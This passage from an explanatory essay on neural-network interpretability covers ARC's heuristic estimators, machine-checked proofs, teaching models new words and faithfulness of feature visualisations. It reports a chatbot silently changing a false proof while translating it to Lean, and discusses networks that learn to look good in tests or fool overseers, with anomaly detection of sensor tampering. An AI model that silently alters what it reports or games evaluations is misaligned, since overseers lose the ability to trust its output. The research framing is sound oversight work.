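Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the guarantee became worthless even for the one-layer networks. The individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Multiplying the matrices out in full avoided the problem but made the proof longer. The researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer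 to layer.

This is a serious obstacle, because large language models have dozens of layers. The networks in the study also lacked the layers of simple neurons that normal transformers have. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to give up worst-case guarantees and settle for well-founded estimates of the typical case.

### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to produce such estimates. *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* says that proof is too strict a standard to be feasible and proposes "heuristic explanations" instead. These would resemble the explanations that mechanistic interpretability produces, but would be defined mathematically so that programs could find and use them automatically.

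A heuristic argument typically treats two things as independent until someone finds a reason not to. Mathematicians reason like this about twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Around one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one $n$ in 190. This estimate is too low because every prime above 2 is odd, so adding 2 gives another odd number, which is more likely to be prime than a number chosen at random. Correcting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, gives about one in 145. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the corrected estimate agrees well with actual counts.

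ARC hopes to use arguments of this kind to estimate how likely a network is to do something rare and disastrous. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled summary $n$ bits long, equals one particular value. If $n$ is large, nobody could find such an input by searching. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability of misbehavior as $2^{-n}$ without finding one. In an early ARC study of small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than ordinary sampling, but it didn't beat methods that search for inputs that produce them.

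More recently, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account, described the "matching sampling principle" as central to the programme. Sampling here means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. A mechanistic estimator instead works out that average from the network's weights, without extrapolating from sampled outputs. The principle is that for any network design and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on networks of that design with random weights.

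Such an explanation is easy to build for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and applies the ReLU. If the inputs are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The average after the ReLU is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. An estimate of this average from running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

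Later layers are harder, because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's method tracks statistics called cumulants, which include the mean and the variance, and calculates how each layer changes them. The researcher reports that this method is more efficient than sampling, on average over random weights, for networks that have layers of simple neurons and receive inputs drawn from a bell curve.

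### A thousand numbers out of a billion

The same post illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with a problem in number theory. Each whole number gets the sign +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 is 2 × 5, so it gets +1, while 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it gets −1. The task is to estimate the average sign of all the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion.

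Suppose we check 1,000 of them and the signs add up to 40, because 520 are positive and 480 are negative. Someone who uses sampling assumes that the other numbers are like these and estimates the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. Someone who uses the mechanistic estimator assumes at the start that each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that knowing one sign doesn't help predict the others. The 1,000 checked numbers contribute 40 to the total and the estimate for the unchecked ones is still zero, so the estimated average is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

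If the signs behave like independent coin tosses, the second estimate is much better. The average of a billion tosses is usually within about 0.00003 of zero, while the average of 1,000 is typically off by 0.03. A sum of 40 is well within what chance would produce.

But the estimator gives the same weight to a surprising result. If the signs had added up to 400, most people would conclude that something makes positive signs more common. The estimator would give $400/2^{30}$, which is still almost zero. ARC answers that such a surprise must have a structural reason, which someone should find and supply to the estimator as "advice". Mathematicians have proved that the signs balance out on average, but not that they are independent.

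Refusing to extrapolate makes more sense for a network that might have learned to look good in tests. The researcher's working definition of "mechanistic" is never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to individual neurons as well as to the whole network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the researcher can't assume they will be correlated on the next.

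Rare failures are another reason for the rule. A network that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If people then used it a million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

### What ARC has not yet worked out

The matching sampling principle concerns networks with random weights, but training gives a network structure, and that structure can make an estimator go wrong. ARC plans to watch for structure as it appears during training and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and engineers would train the network to lower that probability. They would need an estimator whose errors the network couldn't learn to exploit.

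ARC watches the training because the weights alone may not give a checking program enough to work with. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. Weights scrambled like this would still be a complete formal description of the network, but a checking program could learn no more from them than a human reader could.

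The researcher acknowledges that little of this exists. He says ARC uses the word "mechanistic" without a clear definition. ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and he writes that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag".

ARC also hopes to detect when a network's output looks good for the wrong reasons, a task it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, a network might output what people would believe after someone had tampered with their sensors. According to the researcher, nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined conjecture, and he can't say even roughly how it would work.

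Real data has also received little attention. The inputs people give a chatbot don't follow a bell curve, and mathematics alone can't tell us how often people ask for help with homework. The researcher would allow sampling here, because training may have shaped the network's weights to fool us, but nothing has shaped the world to do so. For instance, one could estimate the average input from samples and then calculate the network's behaviour from its weights. He says ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about such problems, although it can now state some of them as definite technical questions.

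Compact proofs show that an explanation nobody reads can support a sound conclusion about a very small trained network. Using heuristic explanations to do the same for large trained networks is still a research proposal.

### Mathematics or stories

A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, questioned whether heuristic explanations could support everything that ARC's *Bird's Eye View* post builds on them. The critic thought ARC's work on independence was useful, but compared its plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple grid-based programs. They argued that what networks learn probably depends on special features of the world and of learning, such as approximate symmetries, so understanding would come from finding suitable language for each phenomenon. They called this kind of work "story-centric". As a test, the critic asked ARC which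 independence assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in an image network, a question for which ARC had offered no guess.

The post's author called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since ARC began work on heuristic explanations, and defended a more modest position. The author was comfortable claiming only that explanations should be mainly mathematical, and considered independence assumptions a reasonable best guess for their form.

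The author preferred mathematics partly for practical reasons. Mechanistic interpretability had so far had little success beating simpler methods at useful tasks. ARC also plans for the worst case, so it needs explanations it can analyse theoretically, and it is unclear how anyone could analyse stories that way. Finally, since a simple, automatic procedure trains networks step by step, a similar procedure might be able to explain them.

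The author also argued that stories will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because such systems will have concepts for which people have no words, and current systems may already have some. This is a good argument against limiting explanations to existing words, but it doesn't show that people must be left out, because mathematicians and scientists regularly invent new terms and teach them to others.

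The critic replied that usefulness is the wrong test for a young science, since by that standard Darwin would have got no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops. But the critic expected the final theory of neural networks to be a complicated formalism in a language that probably doesn't exist yet. By the end they disagreed mainly about method. The critic wanted theorists to start from particular networks and work up to general mathematics, and the author agreed that ARC should look for concrete cases that test its intuitions. The work on permutation networks supports the critic's approach, because researchers had the right general mathematics from the start and still needed several attempts to describe the mechanism.

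### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians have recently had to deal with many unread explanations. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

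Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before, so it rules out many ordinary mistakes. The value of this became clear when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three belonged to a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

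A successful check proves the theorem as stated in Lean, but it doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), using the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The false factorisation gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the expression equals 1. The chatbot silently used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

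Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, which OpenAI had announced the month before. One lemma in the written proof requires $m+4$ derivatives of a function to control the first $m$ derivatives of the solution that comes from it. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires $m+5$, and its proof uses a different argument. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

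Experts may not understand why a theorem is true even when its proof is correct and accurately translated. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, Infobae reports. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and only one checked in Lean. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI holds that machine-produced arguments don't remove the need for human understanding, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) adds that the group called the release the start of a process in which people would need time to make sense of the results.

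These complaints matter more in mathematics than in engineering, because mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere as well as true theorems. An engineer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably accept a correct guarantee without knowing why it holds, but would still have to understand what it guarantees. That is easy for the claim that a network finds the largest of four numbers. For the claim that a network is safe, somebody would first have to define safe behaviour mathematically, which the ARC researcher considers the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

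## The case for new concepts that people can learn

People often learn concepts they had no word or picture for, and some researchers expect them to learn concepts from AI systems too. On this view, a network's concept need not match anything people already know, but it is interpretable only if a person could learn it and use it correctly. A chess idea that no player had thought of before could meet this standard, but a list of a million numbers that only a program can check would not.

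### Why existing words may not be enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is move 37 of a 2016 game of Go that the program AlphaGo won against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move surprised experts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program had recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of and still don't understand.

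Hewitt and colleagues expect a model's concepts to differ from human ones even where a familiar word seems to fit. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has found yet. This caution seems sensible, because the "animal" dimension of one image classifier was high for cages and mesh.

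They concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". The concession weakens the claim in the paper's title, because it makes new words convenient but not strictly necessary. But the convenience can be large. Mathematicians could replace every technical term with its definition, but hardly anyone could follow the result.

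A new word alone doesn't make a concept understandable. Hewitt and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. They think a new word will succeed only if its concept lies in that zone for the people meant to use it.

Those who argue for new concepts think superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, even though it could narrow while machines were catching up with people. This is their answer to the objection that the gap will close without new words because each generation of models has become better at human tasks. The comparison of 162 vision models gives them some support, since larger or more accurate models didn't have more of the widely shared dimensions that people found easiest to interpret.

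### Teaching a language model a new word

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used this table to give new words, or neologisms, to Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google.

They froze all the model's weights and added one vector to its table of word vectors, for an invented word. The vector began as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They added the request "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c stands for the new word, to ordinary questions. They paired each question with an answer of the kind they wanted, such as a single sentence, and one of the model's usual answers. Training on 2,100 of these examples adjusted only the new vector, to make the desired answers more likely. The model therefore behaves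 exactly as before when the word is absent.

Next they asked the model what the word meant. It had seen only examples, never a definition, but it often gave a relevant reply. When asked about a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, it wrote that such answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can make up an answer to such a question, so the researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how far the description moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. For example, if the model normally writes 41 sentences and the training examples have one, a description that brings the model down to 11 closes 75 per cent of the gap (30 of 40 sentences).

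| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions about each new word. On average, the descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, but a high score doesn't prove that a description is right. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. Random characters are only one kind of wrong answer, so a person who read the description might misunderstand what the new word usually produces.

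### The word "lack"

The method of testing descriptions grew out of an accident. The researchers had trained a word on one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms, which included "lack". Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, recalls that they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and considered the result a failure. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". When they requested a tiramisu recipe this way, the instructions were reduced to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65 per cent of the way to the training examples.

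"Lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never been given the new vector. The median length of its replies fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they seem odd or unrelated to people but reliably change a model's behaviour in the same way as the new word.

Nobody has established why "lack" works. The researchers considered whether the models might be confusing it with a similar-looking word such as "laconic", but found no synonym that shares its parts. Gemma's list also included "absence" and "no", so perhaps the models treat a "lack answer" as one with most things left out. That would make the word less alien than it first seems. The word's effect on Gemini suggests that the association isn't a quirk of Gemma's weights, but both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data. Hewitt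 adds that asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone, so in that respect "lack" described the training examples better than the researchers' own label.

These experiments are better evidence that models can learn words from people than that people can learn concepts from models, because people already knew what flattery and short answers were. One experiment in the position paper did start from the model's own preferences. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for those it scored highly. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for an "extremely" good recipe in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when asked for an "extremely not" good one. But the average scores for the two kinds of request were only 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and nobody tested whether a person could learn to tell which answers Gemma would prefer.

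### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows promising moves several turns ahead. For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that a concept lay behind the preference and that it corresponded to a direction $v$ in the network's activations. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation at the same point in a rejected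 line. They looked for a direction with

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t,$$

so that the concept is at least as strong throughout the preferred line. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions can meet this condition, so they compared the preferred line with several rejected ones and chose directions with few non-zero entries.

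Some of the resulting candidates would be familiar to players or would apply only to a single position. To find complex concepts, the researchers had started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if the student learned much faster from its positions than from random ones. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

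The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The test is objective, but it can't rule out that a player has already had the idea. The researchers accept that a concept may closely resemble known ones and be new only in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces.

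*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those positions before attempting new positions for the same concepts. Positions were assigned randomly to come before or after the teaching. The players never received a name or description of any concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

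| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the gain calculated from the counts is 9. Together the players went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

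Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be chance but is much weaker evidence.

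The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. Judging by the numbers, only one player tested each concept, on about four positions before the teaching and four after. A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. The researchers trained early versions of AlphaZero on random positions as well as on the concept's own, so they could separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general. The grandmasters may simply have started to look for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players, who look for unusual ideas anyway, but they can't say how much it mattered.

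One of the concepts illustrates what the players had to learn. In the first position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, where it helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which tempts Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the extra move is not wasted. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

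The researchers described the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and restrict the opponent's plans. They admitted that this description may not capture it fully, and that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, this is a good example of someone learning a concept that nobody can yet name properly. But it is hard to rule out that the grandmaster learned several separate tricks instead.

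### Whether people could learn every important concept

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi state the hope behind such studies as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that neural networks have few or no important alien concepts. They call a concept alien if a network relies on it but nobody could ever translate it into terms people understand.

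The strong form of the principle states that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, if the intelligence falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Both forms concern what people could understand in principle, given enough time, good explanations, and tools to extend their memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the class of complexity for others to define, and they don't argue that the principle is true. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. This claim is plausible for explanations meant for people to read, but ARC's estimators could work even if the weak form is false, because a program can calculate a probability without using human concepts.

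They compare the principle to the result that a universal computer can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds can likewise explain any other mind of the same class. The comparison gives the principle little support, though, because a person can simulate a system without being able to explain it. With enough paper, a person could simulate Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion weights. At one multiplication a second, producing one token would take more than a century, and the person would then know which token the model produced but not why.

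Their account of how networks generalise gives a better reason for optimism. A network does well on new inputs because it has learned regularities in its training data, and anything regular has a description shorter than a full list of cases. But a description can be much shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person to learn, as the weights of a language model are.

Some evidence supports the weak form. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, although it had never seen a human game. The task seems to have led people and the program to some of the same ideas. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can also learn some of the ideas they had missed.

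However, those results are weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidates, keeping only those that another network could learn quickly from examples. People might still be able to learn some of the discarded concepts, which may have been too narrow to be worth teaching or may have needed a different kind of lesson. The participants were also among the strongest 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. If only players that strong can learn a concept, it is still humanly learnable, but most people would have to trust those players' account of it.

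The strong form of the principle is difficult to refute. If nobody understands a network's concept after years of trying, an optimist can always say that the right explanation hasn't been found. Testing the principle would require a limit on the length of the explanation or the learner's time.

### Patterns that people do not see

Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence against explanatory optimism. Researchers had known for years that they could change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that people see no difference. Many considered this a malfunction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers respond to real patterns in photographs that help predict the right answer but that people don't notice.

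To test this, they altered photographs until a classifier gave a wrong answer, then used that answer as the label. A picture that any person would call a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It did far better than guessing, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

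Hewitt and colleagues accept that people will not be able to reason about examples like these, and use the examples to argue that human and machine concepts won't converge. But this inability also counts against the hope that people can learn whatever machines know. A new word would be of little use if nobody could recognise or predict the pattern it named.

Later work makes the evidence less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels. They concluded that the patterns are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to generally useful features. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked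 more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance. So human vision is somewhat sensitive to these alterations, even when people don't notice them.

An optimist could also point out that people understand many things they can't see. Physicists can measure ultraviolet light and know how it behaves, for example. If researchers found a short formula for one of the classifier's patterns, people could learn what the pattern does without perceiving it. This is a good reply to the claim that the 2019 experiment refutes the principle, but it depends on such formulas existing. The pattern might instead be a slight tendency spread over thousands of pixels, with no description much shorter than a list of those pixels.

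These patterns should count as knowledge because they help a classifier label photographs it has never seen, which is the usual test of whether a network has generalised. Excluding them to save the principle would make it true by definition. Engineers can train classifiers to rely less on such patterns, though this usually makes them somewhat less accurate. For some uses, that may be better than trying to teach the patterns to people.

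### Whether correct use is enough

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they test whether a person or system has a concept by checking whether it helps them solve new problems. This makes learning measurable, but the grandmasters' answers suggest that someone can use a concept correctly without understanding it.

In one position described in the 2023 version, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move, a pawn advance to g4, before any teaching, but missed the quiet queen move and slow pawn advance that were supposed to follow. The answer still counted as correct. After the teaching, the same player chose the wrong move in another position for that concept. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. Those answers counted as wrong, although the players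 may have understood the idea but trusted their old habits more.

The word "lack" is an even simpler case. Anyone who has read about the experiment can use the word to shorten Gemma's replies, but they have learned only that it has this effect. They would have to guess what Gemma would write if they asked for a "lack" poem or an answer that was "not at all lack". Someone who understands "concise" has a good idea of what to expect if they make the same requests with that word. Being able to predict results in this way is close to de Regt and Dieks's criterion of intelligibility.

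Correct use is therefore stronger evidence of understanding the more the new cases differ from the lessons. A learner should also be able to say when the concept doesn't apply and what would happen if the situation changed. The grandmaster who had put the bishop on e3 gave some evidence of this kind of understanding. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player explained that moving the bishop to g5 first would provoke a pawn move that spoils one of Black's plans and gives White's pawns something to attack. But the player had already seen the solution, so the explanation is weaker evidence than a prediction.

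Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, which would help them learn why it rejects the alternatives. The same positions could also test players' understanding. The queen sacrifice loses if Black's pawn is still on its original square, and a player who could foresee this without working through the moves would show a better grasp of the idea than one who had only found the bishop move.

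## Whether pictures and labels report what the network computes

An explanation of a network is faithful if it describes what the network actually computes. A picture or label can be clear and memorable without being faithful, just as a grandmaster who has learned to find AlphaZero's moves may be relying on an idea that AlphaZero doesn't use. Faithfulness is separate from coverage, which is how much of a network's processing the pictures and labels describe. "Curve" is a fairly faithful label for ten neurons in InceptionV1, but it leaves out the thousands of others.

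### Predicting a response from pictures

If a picture shows what a part of a network responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict that part's response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly activated one unit of InceptionV1 and images that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

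People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images made by feature visualisation and 92 per cent of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. When they saw just one example, they scored 65 per cent with synthetic images and 73 per cent with photographs. Experts and lay people showed the same pattern.

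The synthetic images do carry information about the network, but less than a handful of photographs do. In the test, one of the two new photographs came from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom, so someone could score even 92 per cent and still have little idea how the unit responds to a typical photograph.

A harder test is whether people can tell what makes a unit respond. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which square would change the unit's response more. People were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 68 per cent after seeing synthetic images. Other aids, such as photographs, helped almost as much, giving 66 to 67 per cent.

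Bigger networks have not made the task easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine image models for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). None of the models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old by then, and the newest ones seemed harder. The 2026 comparison of 162 vision models supports the same conclusion.

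### Why a clear image can mislead

An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that in feature visualisation, researchers adjust the procedure as well as the image. They try different penalties for unnatural-looking images and keep the penalties that produce images they find easier to understand. The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Images produced this way can suggest what a unit does, but they can't show that networks learn features people understand, because researchers would have changed any procedure whose images made no sense to them.

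Many of the penalties suppress fine, repetitive patterns that strongly excite a lot of neurons but that people often can't see. Whether this is a mistake depends on what ordinary photographs contain. Suppose a neuron's response is $c + 10p$, where $c$ measures how strongly an image shows a curve and $p$ measures a fine pattern, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If photographs never contain the pattern, the neuron is in practice a curve detector. The image that excites it most has $c = 1$ and $p = 1$, so the pattern supplies 10 of the total response of 11. Penalizing fine patterns is reasonable in this case, because it removes the pattern and leaves a picture of a curve.

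But if photographs often contain a trace of the pattern, with $p = 0.05$, that trace adds 0.5 to the response, as much as a half-strength curve. The same penalty now hides a pattern that matters, yet the finished picture looks identical in both cases. The second case is a practical concern, because classifiers in the experiments with relabelled photographs of dogs and cats did learn from patterns that people overlook.

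The essay's argument is limited, however, because researchers generally apply the same penalties to every neuron. The penalties can't explain why one neuron's image shows curves and another's shows fur, so that difference must come mostly from the network.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that feature visualisation produced arbitrary images unrelated to how the networks processed normal photographs. They also found that unaltered networks process synthetic images very differently from photographs, and they proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

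Freiesleben and König describe a likely cause in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023). A network learns from a limited range of inputs, and an image optimised from noise usually lies far outside that range. Networks that learned from the same data and are equally accurate on it can give different outputs for such an image. The image's effect on a neuron is a real fact about the network, but it may not matter for any photograph the network will receive.

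These criticisms are strong against anyone who relies on a picture alone, but much weaker against the work on curve detectors, where Cammarata and colleagues also used photographs, drawn curves and a small network that they wired by hand. Freiesleben and König themselves reject the idea that a method is wrong because someone can trick it. They argue that any simple explanation of a complicated network has to leave things out, so researchers should combine methods that leave out different things.

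### Labels that depend on the examples

Photographs and sentences from real datasets avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, but someone still has to choose the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron or direction and looked for what the sentences had in common. They often found an obvious pattern, but when they repeated the search in another collection of text, the same direction seemed to stand for something else.

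Suppose, for example, that a direction's strength is the number of dates in a sentence plus the number of musical terms. In a collection of concert reviews, the strongest examples would be full of musical terms, and in a history book they would be full of dates. Two people who each studied only one of these sources would label the direction differently. Both would have good evidence, but both would miss half of what the direction responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets, because each contains only a narrow slice of possible English.

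The difficulty remains with sparse autoencoders and automatic labelling. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied both to language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet the labels predicted their features' responses about as well as they did for trained models.

One likely reason is that the input was still ordinary text. Even in a random network, "court" produces different activations from "banana". A sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever "court" appears, and a language model will label it correctly. But that label describes the text and isn't evidence of what the network learned in training.

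Researchers can control for this by running the same procedure on a random network and counting only what a trained network adds, such as features that respond to the same idea in different words. Kim and colleagues used random pictures in a similar way to reject meaningless concept activation vectors.

A label can pass these controls even if the network doesn't use the concept it names. Freiesleben and König cite evidence that removing a neuron that "represents" wings from a bird classifier hardly affects its answers about birds with different wings. They add that common training methods penalise networks for relying too heavily on single neurons. The result is therefore harder to interpret than they suggest, because a network may use the concept of a wing but represent it across many neurons. Removing one of InceptionV1's ten curve detectors might also change very little.

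Swapping one concept for another is a better causal test than removing a neuron, because removal can show only that the neuron matters. If a direction means "spider", replacing it with the direction for "ant" should change particular answers in particular ways.

### The words a language model is ready to say

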